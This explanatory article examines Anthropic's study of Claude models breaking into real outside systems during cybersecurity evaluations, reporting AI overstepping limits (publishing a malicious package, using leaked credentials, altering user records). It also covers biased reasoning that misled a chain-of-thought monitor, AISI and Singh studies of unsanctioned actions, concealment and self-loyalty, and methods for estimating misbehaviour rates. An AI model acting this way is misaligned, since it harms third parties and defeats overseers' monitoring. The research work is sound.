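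Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped after recognising the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and altered user records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside party's system after losing access to its target and trying unsuccessfully to abandon the task. Anthropic has not yet studied that incident in as much depth as the others.

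Anthropic had disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, only a week after it started reviewing transcripts, according to the timeline it gave then. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, because the models' reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

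The later assessment relies heavily on resampling. Researchers take the transcript up to a chosen point, edit something in it, and let the model continue many times. An LLM judge counts how often the model still takes the harmful action. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulates the computer systems' responses. Starting in the middle preserves the history that led to the act, which matters when a run has lasted for hours. But that history may already include misconduct, and the model may be continuing a pattern it would not have started.

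### Mythos 5 and the simulation

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. If the model attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. Researchers went back to the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of continuations, the same as before.

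The belief still affected what the model did. When the researchers added a line stating that the connection led to a live system on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have been willing to act as long as it had any doubt that the system was real. That differs from both an honest mistake and a readiness to attack systems it was certain were real. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

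It also found what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response the original model had received from the computer systems, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of these responses to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

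The difference between those figures overstates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question about each response, while the original model could move on without comment and did so 27 percent of the time. The original model also had a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, because the prompt had described one. The comparison would be fairer if the copies had received that part of the prompt too.

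Other results make it less likely that the model was honestly mistaken. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect the real world. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 percent of answers. Later, although it had seen more evidence that the internet was real, the figure was mostly between 5 and 25 percent, and for a long stretch it was close to zero. The model also admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when told that its answer was a private note no operator would read, compared with 13 percent otherwise. When it conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

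The model may have continued partly because it had already started. When researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, it stopped immediately in 90 percent of continuations, but it stopped in only 40 percent when it had already taken three more turns after the reminder.

Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts using a tool that translates the model's activations into text. In 44 of the 234 actions (19 percent) in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the text indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning.

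### How the other two models differed

The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75 percent of the time. The model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, but this is weak evidence of good intentions, because when researchers replayed that moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 about 43 percent of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent, and if they were not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

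The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, but it always stopped when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the systems were real. When they gave it a way to end the task without penalty at the point where it lost its original target, it always took that option within four turns. This fits a drive to finish a task it could not abandon, rather than a wish to attack outsiders.

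Every answer from this model also included at least a partial admission of bias. But in the example Anthropic published, the question itself described how the model had explained away the evidence, so some of the admissions may be agreement with the person asking.

When asked at various points in the transcript, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company 89 percent of the time and answered that it had permission 75 percent of the time. It judged that the company was probably taking part in the exercise. To test the first belief, researchers made the target look more real by adding a registration record for an established business. The rate at which the model engaged with the target barely changed, at 67 percent compared with 69 percent without the record. To test the belief about permission, they added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted. The rate fell to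 23 percent, and most of the remaining engagement was reading information without changing anything. A direct message from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

| Model | Its explanation | Change with little or no effect | Change that stopped the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Stronger signs that the systems were real | An unambiguous statement that they were real |
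| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | The name of a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the systems were real |
| Opus 4.7 | The real company was part of the exercise | Evidence that the company was real | A message prohibiting access |

A single explanation of "Claude's motive" would leave out these differences. A clearer warning about permission might have stopped Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 needed to be certain that the systems were real. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

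### When the reasoning misleads a monitor

The Mythos 5 case also exposed a weakness in monitors that read the chain of thought. Anthropic ran an LLM monitor, designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, on the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because the talk of a simulation led it to treat the stakes as unreal. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

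The reasoning helped the monitor flag the internal research model's incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. So although monitors nearly always did better with the chain of thought in OpenAI's earlier comparison, it may not help in a particular case. An operator can run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ. That costs more and would produce extra false alarms in exercises that really are simulated.

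### Looking for causes in training

Resampling can show what a decision depended on, but not how the model came to decide that way. Anthropic searched its training data for an origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation, which was true in those episodes.

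Anthropic has better evidence about what might have helped. It excluded some tasks designed to teach appropriate limits from the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, it continued training from a halfway point with a larger set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers excluding the tasks a mistake.

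It also rebuilt the exercise in simulation and ran several models through it 150 times each. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so these runs can't show whether they would mistake a real system for a simulated one.

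In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded in an August 2026 report that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring carried it out in 38 percent of runs. This fits METR's interpretation, although an experiment on another company's model can't confirm what motivated OpenAI's agents.

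Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its own four incidents. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. An independent investigation is valuable because Anthropic designed the tests of its own models, and other Claude models helped run them.

### Lessons from ape-language research

Scientists have misjudged other minds before. In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams believed they had taught apes to use language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to express a new idea. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded every interaction and found that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange,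 and that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. They ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions, state their theories clearly, and avoid describing models in mental terms without good reason. A clear theory of Nim's signing would have needed an alternative to compare it with, such as that he signed almost at random until he got what he wanted. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they say the risk is serious enough to deserve better evidence.

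Singh and colleagues' work meets several of these demands. They listed competing explanations and ran a control with routine material, which could have shown that the warnings to investors were unrelated to surveillance. They also found something like the prompting of Nim in their own experiment. The note from R1's earlier self included the sentence "I hope you understand why I did this". When they removed it, R1 concealed the tampering much less often, so some of its apparent loyalty to itself came from their wording. Their first conclusion about o3 was weaker because they had tested mainly the benign explanation.

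Anthropic's assessment began with a few striking transcripts, the kind of evidence that Summerfield and colleagues distrust. The researchers then used resampling to measure how often the behaviour occurred, and edited the evidence to make the systems look more real in some versions and less real in others. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its interpretation. The company defines recklessness mostly in terms of behaviour, which outsiders can test. The suggestion that Mythos 5 may not have sincerely believed its statements has much less support, and Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

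### Comparing many influences

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes the most systematic attempt to move beyond anecdotes. Researchers built 11 environments in which a model could take unsanctioned actions (ones that violate norms or people's intentions), such as deleting messages that proposed restricting it. They randomly switched 12 features of the situation on and off across more than 600,000 runs with 23 models.

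They classed six of the features as strategic because they would matter to a model pursuing its own goals. These included a threat to the model's continued operation, monitoring by humans, and a conflict between the model's goals and its operators' goals. The other six, such as the date of the scenario or an explicit instruction not to misbehave, do not change what a model would gain by misbehaving.

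Across models, the strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in behaviour. A conflict of goals and an explicit goal each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned action by roughly 1.5. Adding a conflict of goals would therefore raise the rate of unsanctioned action from 2 percent of runs to about 3 percent, or from 50 percent to 60 percent.

UK AISI concludes that earlier examples of misconduct were partly signs of real misalignment in those situations, not just isolated failures. But instructions also had large effects, including instructions to avoid misalignment or to consult humans when unsure, and a purely goal-driven model would not respond this way. The even split is also weak evidence by itself, because a different choice of features would have produced a different split, and researchers have no settled way to decide which features count as strategic.

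Random variation on this scale shows that a conflict of goals changes behaviour, but not why. A model might delete the messages because deletion serves its own goals, or because the conflict draws its attention to that option. Researchers could test the second explanation by making the option just as prominent without a conflict. If deletions rose as much, the conflict might increase deletions only by drawing attention to the option.

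## Estimate how common the behaviour is

Experiments such as UK AISI's measure how often models misbehave in situations that researchers built. An operator also needs to know how often its model misbehaves in ordinary use. It already knows the flag rate, the share of transcripts that its detector flags, but this includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms can account for most or even all of the flag rate.

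### Correct the flag rate

If p is the share of transcripts that are true cases, then

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the true flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave an adjustment known as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

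Suppose that a detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 0.5 percent of transcripts. If its specificity is 99.6 percent, then

p = (0.005 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.796 ≈ 0.13 percent

At a specificity of 99.5 percent, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce all the flags.

| Specificity | Estimated share of true cases |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.50% |
| 99.7% | 0.25% |
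| 99.6% | 0.13% |
| 99.5% | 0% |
| 99.4% | −0.13% |

A negative estimated share is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity, according to Ausvet's online calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*. An operator that gets a negative estimate should measure the specificity again on its own traffic instead of reporting that the behaviour never occurs.

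Sensitivity affects this estimate much less. If it were 60 percent instead of 80, the estimate at 99.6 percent specificity would rise only from 0.13 to 0.17 percent.

Few teams know their specificity this precisely. If a detector flags 4 of 1,000 innocent transcripts, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 percent, and the share of true cases could be from zero to about 0.5 percent. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.4 percent to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 61,000 innocent transcripts.

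### Use precision instead

It is often easier to check a few hundred flags and measure their precision. The share of true cases is then

p = flag rate × precision / sensitivity

In the example, about 20 percent of flags are correct, which again gives 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8 ≈ 0.13 percent.

A detector that covers several behaviours needs a separate precision estimate for each. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searched 1.5 million user messages to chatbots for word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's restrictions). An LLM judge then checked a sample of the flags in each category. Quotations, fiction and translation requests counted as false alarms. The last column of the table is roughly the product of the two columns before it.

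| Category | Messages flagged | Precision | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.79% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Demanding speech | 0.45% | 16.5% | 0.07% |
| Sexual coercion | 0.45% | 73.1% | 0.32% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.43% | 82.4% | 0.35% |
| Identity hate | 0.01% | 1.3% | 0.0002% |

Before the adjustment, profanity looked like the most common form of mistreatment. Afterwards, jailbreaks and sexual coercion were each more than three times as common as profanity. Only 1 of the 76 identity-hate flags that the judge checked was genuine.

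Zeng and colleagues also had labels from OpenAI's moderation system, which detects toxic content whether or not it is aimed at the chatbot. They combined its harassment and hate labels with the word patterns:

| Flagged by | Messages | Precision | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Moderation labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |

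The flags cover 3.0 percent of messages, but the estimated true cases come to only 0.90 percent.

This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add missed cases, because it doesn't divide by sensitivity. When the researchers checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, they found 4 cases of mistreatment. If those 29 were typical, about 14 percent of unflagged messages would contain mistreatment, far more than the detectors found. Twenty-nine messages are too few to estimate a rate, and the check used a broader definition of mistreatment, but the result is a good reason not to treat 0.90 percent as the total rate.

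The 6,403 jailbreak flags came from only 2,199 different texts, since people copy jailbreak prompts from one another, so the number of flags doesn't show how many users were hostile. The messages date from 2023 and come mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test and compare models, so Zeng and colleagues warn against applying the rates to ordinary chatbot use.

### Label a random sample

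Reviewers can estimate the share of transcripts that are true cases without knowing the detector's sensitivity, by using the same random sample of unflagged transcripts that reveals its missed cases. Suppose the detector flags 5,000 of a million transcripts. Reviewers label 500 of the flagged transcripts and find 100 true cases, which suggests about 1,000 true cases among all 5,000. They also label 1,000 of the 995,000 unflagged transcripts.

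If they find one true case among these, it represents 995 others, and the estimate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If they find none, the estimate stays at 0.1 percent, but there could still plausibly be about 3,000 missed cases.

The team can reduce this uncertainty by labelling a larger share of the unflagged transcripts that are more likely to be true cases. It might label 1 in 20 of those that scored just below the threshold and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, then count each true case in the first group as 20 and each in the second as 1,000. The estimate is right on average as long as every transcript had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

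Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with an automatic detector's verdicts on everything. In its basic form,

estimate = average verdict on all cases + average of (human label − verdict) in a random sample

where a true case counts as 1 and an innocent one as 0. Suppose that an LLM judge marks 12 percent of 100,000 replies as flattering. Reviewers label 1,000 of them at random and find that the judge wrongly marked 30 and missed 10. The correction is (10 − 30) / 1,000, or −2 percent, so the estimate is 10 percent. Its margin of error is about 1.25 percentage points either way, compared with 1.9 if the team had used only the 1,000 human labels.

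The random sample corrects the judge's errors on average, however bad the judge is. But a bad judge makes the estimate less precise, and for rare behaviour the basic method can be less precise than using the random sample alone. The detector that flags 0.5 percent of transcripts makes more than three times as many errors as there are true cases, so correcting for them adds more random variation than its verdicts remove. A later version, PPI++, gives the verdicts less weight when they don't help.

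### Potential and actual distortion in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Their screening model discarded irrelevant conversations and those in which the user had malicious aims, which left 110,233, or 7.4 percent.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of these for three kinds of potential harm: distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing the user's moral judgement, and taking over personal decisions. If it rated the potential for a harm as moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred (the paper's term is "actualized"), such as a user sending a message that Claude had drafted and later writing "it wasn't me".

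About 1,140 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential for reality distortion. Opus found signs of actual reality distortion in about 720 conversations (0.048 percent). It found actual cases involving personal decisions in 0.018 percent of conversations, and none involving moral judgement.

The 720 conversations with signs of actual distortion are not all among the 1,140 rated severe, because Opus also looked for actual distortion where the potential was only moderate. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 gives 63 percent, but this is therefore not the share of severe cases that led to a distorted belief. The paper's analysis of moderate and severe reality distortion potential drew on 7,200 conversations. If those are all the conversations with either rating, about one in ten showed signs of actual distortion.

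The "severe" label also covers more than confirmed delusions. Under the written criteria, a reply that gave fabricated information could get the same rating.

To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 English conversations on the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment. Opus chose exactly the same level for 74 percent of these 350 ratings. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases, which helps to test whether Opus recognises them but not how often it calls an ordinary conversation severe. If it did so for 0.5 percent of the 110,233 screened conversations, it would produce about 550 false cases, nearly half of the 1,140. A test on 50 conversations is too small to detect an error rate that low.

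The screening model missed about 12 percent of the relevant conversations in a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. It discarded 78 percent of conversations in that test but 93 percent in the main sample, so its miss rate in the main sample may be different.

Sharma and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.052 percent for actual reality distortion. The interval covers only chance variation from sampling conversations, not Opus's mistakes. They say their figures are not high-precision estimates.

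### Is the actual rate a lower bound?

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound. This is true only if the classifier missed more real cases than it wrongly counted.

It certainly missed some, because the researchers examined single conversations and couldn't see what a user wrote the next day. Opus also never checked conversations that the screening model had discarded or rated below moderate.

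False positives inflate the estimate. The study counted statements such as "you've opened my eyes" as a sign of actual distortion, but a user who writes this may have held the belief already, or may be right. The study's scale for users who treat Claude as an authority over them also wrongly flagged conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master". These were the second most common of the five types that the researchers identified among the flagged conversations.

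The researchers adjusted the instructions for detecting actual distortion until the output matched their own judgement on "a handful of positive examples". They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many false detections when they searched a larger dataset for those examples. This makes a very high error rate unlikely, but even a moderate one would substantially inflate the count. If Opus wrongly marked 5 percent of the 7,200 conversations as actual distortion, 360 of the 720 cases would be false.

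Even then, 720 would be too low if Opus had missed more than 360 real cases. That seems likely, because most users have no reason to tell a chatbot what they did after talking to it. So the researchers probably did undercount, but this conclusion depends on a judgement about users they couldn't observe. Having people check a few hundred of the 720 cases would at least show how many are false.

### OpenAI's mental health estimates

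In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It counted both users and messages:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users show more than one type of sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. All the figures describe users' state, not whether replies made anyone worse.

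The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the first percentage into about 560,000 people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. This number is less certain than it looks. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the cases, but it doesn't report sensitivity or specificity in its announcement, so readers can't correct the estimate.

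If the system had a sensitivity of 80 percent and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of users without signs, the corrected figure would be about 600,000 people. If it wrongly flagged 0.05 percent, the figure would be about 200,000. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers for such rare events, and that its estimates may shift substantially as its methods and users change.

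### Errors that create a pattern

Classifier errors can also make two groups look different when they are not. *“You” Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared LLM labels with human ones on 1.25 million comments from news sites. The human label was "toxic" if at least half of a comment's raters called it toxic. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each further level of reply in a thread according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5's labels.

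Haiku tended to flag harmless comments that contained the word "you". It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread are more often addressed to another commenter, so Haiku raised more false alarms there. When the researchers replaced "you" with "they" in a sample of threads, two-thirds of the error in the trend disappeared.

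Other raters read about 9,900 replies along with the comments they answered, and they found no rise either. This makes it less likely that Haiku had detected real hostility that the first raters missed because they read each comment without the one it answered.

The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, made the false trend worse. It divides a slope by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was about 0.46 for Haiku, so the rise grew from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The formula assumes that error rates are the same throughout the data, but Haiku's were higher in deep replies.

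High agreement with human labels also doesn't rule out a false trend. Yue and Vance calculate that a labeller with excellent agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.9) could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Changing the prompt didn't help either. The error increased when Haiku was told that addressing someone is not in itself toxic.

Human labels from every part of the comparison can solve the problem. Yue and Vance use the LLM's scores to choose which comments people label, favouring those that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. In simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise. PPI++, which samples uniformly, was less reliable for some trends because a small uniform sample rarely includes the few comments that matter most. In the worst case, its 95 percent intervals contained the right answer only 55 percent of the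 time.

An operator could make a similar mistake when asking whether long conversations lead to more manipulation. If users share more personal details as a conversation goes on, and the detector tends to flag personal language, it will flag long conversations more often even if they contain no more manipulation. Labelling separate samples of short and long conversations would reveal the error.

### Changes over time

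A detector's flag rate can rise without the model behaving worse. If the specificity of the detector with 80 percent sensitivity fell from 99.6 to 99.5 percent, its flag rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 percent with no change in the behaviour. An update to the detector could lower the specificity, as could a change in the traffic, such as more users writing fiction.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of topics. About 8 percent of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development. If relationship conversations grew from 10 to 20 percent of traffic and the rate for everything else stayed at 1 percent, the overall rate would rise from 1.7 to 2.4 percent, even though the rate within each topic hadn't changed.

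Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. This rise is hard to explain. The releases can't be the whole explanation, because the share rose gradually over several months. High-risk topics also became more common, but that doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the rates increased within those topics as well.

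People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Better models could also have contributed to the rise. If they made fewer simple mistakes, fewer users would have submitted complaints about wrong answers, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

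Comparisons between models have the same weakness. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the share of conversations in which users harassed the model ranged from 0.54 to 7.21 percent, depending on the model. Most of this difference came from who used each model and what they wanted to do with it, rather than from models provoking abuse. Harassment in the first message, which users write before the model has replied, varied from 0.20 to 7.03 percent, while harassment after a reply varied only from 0.34 to 2.26 percent.

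Operators can also change which conversations a model receives. For example, OpenAI began moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations from other models to safer ones. This could lower the original models' flag rates and raise the safer models' rates, even if no model changed how it replied.

Running the old and new detectors on the same transcripts shows whether the detector caused a change in the flag rate. Comparing users' first messages from each period helps to show whether the users have changed, and giving the old and new models the same set of messages helps to show whether the model has. People should also label a fresh random sample from each period before the operator deletes the transcripts. Sharma and colleagues had to use user-rated conversations to study the trend because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a shorter time.

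## Interpret a search that finds nothing

Sometimes reviewers check every flag and find no true cases. The formulas for correcting a flag rate are little help here, because they give an estimate of zero whether the detector scanned a hundred transcripts or a hundred million.

A search will usually produce flags even when there are no true cases to find. A detector that wrongly flags 0.4 percent of innocent transcripts should raise about 400 false alarms in 100,000 of them. If it raises none, someone should check that it was running.

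### The rule of three

Suppose a detector that catches half of true cases is run on 100,000 independent transcripts. The table shows how likely the search is to find nothing at various rates of the behaviour.

| True rate | Expected hits | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

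Finding nothing is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, because at that rate the search would find nothing less than 1 percent of the time. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

To put an upper bound on the rate, statisticians look for the highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. If a perfect detector reads n independent transcripts and the true rate is p, that rate satisfies

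(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were claiming that no patient had died in their series of keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3 percent.

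If a detector catches only a share s of true cases, the bound becomes 3 / (n × s), because it has in effect searched fewer transcripts. For 100,000 transcripts, the bound is 0.003 percent if the detector catches every case and 0.006 percent if it catches half. Some software gives a higher bound for the same data. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that the company's Prism program leaves a 2.5 percent chance that the true rate is above the bound, instead of 5 percent. This raises the bound from about 3 / n to about 3.7 / n.

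The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and agent runs often aren't. If the 100,000 transcripts came from 200 test environments, and a flaw in an environment affected either all of its runs or none, the team would have only 200 independent cases. It could conclude only that at most 1.5 percent of environments have the flaw.

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95 percent bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. For example, a team might search the same 100,000 transcripts for 20 behaviours with a perfect detector and find none. The upper bound for each behaviour is then 0.003 percent, and the 20 bounds add up to 0.06 percent. But no transcript contained any of the behaviours, so the bound on the share of transcripts with at least one is still 0.003 percent.

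The paper recommends starting from a prior (a probability distribution over possible rates, based on what people already know) and updating it with the search result. Two common priors meant to express no knowledge give different average rates, about 0.001 percent and 0.0005 percent, after a search of 100,000 transcripts finds nothing. A prior based on earlier models would use more information, but people may dispute how relevant those models are, so it makes sense to publish the bound as well.

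### Plant known cases

The bound depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is hard to measure for rare behaviour. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts doesn't work well, because if 1 in 100,000 of them is a true case, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find one.

The team can instead write or stage transcripts that contain the behaviour, mix them with real ones, and count how many of the planted transcripts the search finds. If it finds 80 of 100, its sensitivity is about 80 percent, with a plausible range of 71 to 87 percent. At 80 percent sensitivity, if the search finds nothing in 100,000 real transcripts, the upper bound on the behaviour's rate is about 0.004 percent. If the search finds all 30 of 30 planted transcripts, it could still be missing up to 10 percent of such cases, by the rule of three.

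Planted cases should enter the search before the first filter and go through every later stage, including human review. If a filter passes 90 percent of true cases and a judge flags 90 percent of those, the whole search catches 81 percent. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, and the team has to remove the planted cases before counting real ones.

The measured sensitivity applies only to cases like the planted ones. People who know what the detector looks for tend to write examples it can recognise, so someone else should write at least some of them. Past incidents with the names and details changed are also useful test cases. None of these tests measures how well the search would find a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

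### Compare two detectors

If a search finds some cases, a second detector can help estimate how many the search missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many of the animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that one detector finds 40 true cases, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Together they have found 50 different cases. The first detector found 20 of the second one's 30, so its sensitivity appears to be two-thirds. If its 40 cases are two-thirds of the total, the total is

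40 × 30 / 20 = 60

and 10 cases remain unseen. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be as high as about 70.

Reviewers have to remove false alarms first, because false alarms raised by only one detector inflate the estimate. The detectors' misses also have to be independent. If there were another 40 cases in a language that neither detector handles, the counts of 40, 30 and 20 would be the same, and the estimate would still be 60 although the true total would be 100. Language models often make the same errors, so two LLM judges will probably give an estimate that is too low. A detector that reads an agent's reasoning and one that reads network logs are a better pair, but if each specialises in a different kind of case, the small overlap makes the estimate too high.

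The method fails when neither detector finds anything, since the formula then divides zero by zero. The team is left with planted cases.

### How Anthropic searched for break-ins

Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems shows how an apparently thorough search can miss something. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs.

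Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on AI agents for the search. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, from runs that also turned out to have internet access. One of these transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, but it may have found less serious ones.

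Finding the known incidents again is a useful but weak check. A search with a sensitivity of only 47 percent would find all four known incidents about 5 percent of the time. If there were four more incidents, it would miss all of them about 8 percent of the time. The known incidents were also probably easier to find than unknown ones would be, because Anthropic had already studied them. All four came from environments built by the same outside company, Irregular, so finding them is little evidence that the search would recognise a break-in that began somewhere else.

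The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 6 in a billion for 481 million transcripts, assuming perfect detection. That would be a misleading forecast because most of the transcripts came from situations unlike the misconfigured exercises, and the rate in those exercises was much higher.

### Failures of coverage and detection

The first search missed the fourth incident because it didn't include the relevant transcript. This was a failure of coverage, which a more accurate detector would not have prevented. In a failure of detection, the detector reads the transcript but doesn't flag it. Some monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed one of the other incidents this way, because they treated the environment as simulated when the model's reasoning described it that way.

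A search can miss harm because the detector fails to flag a transcript or because the transcript was never scanned. Planted cases can reveal both failures, but only if the team sends them through the same route as real traffic. Cases added to a folder of transcripts already selected for scanning test only whether the detector flags them. The team should also compare the number of transcripts scanned with an independent count, such as billing records, and explain any difference.

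A more serious coverage failure affected Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, where about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so no flags from these exchanges could reach a reviewer, whatever people had asked.

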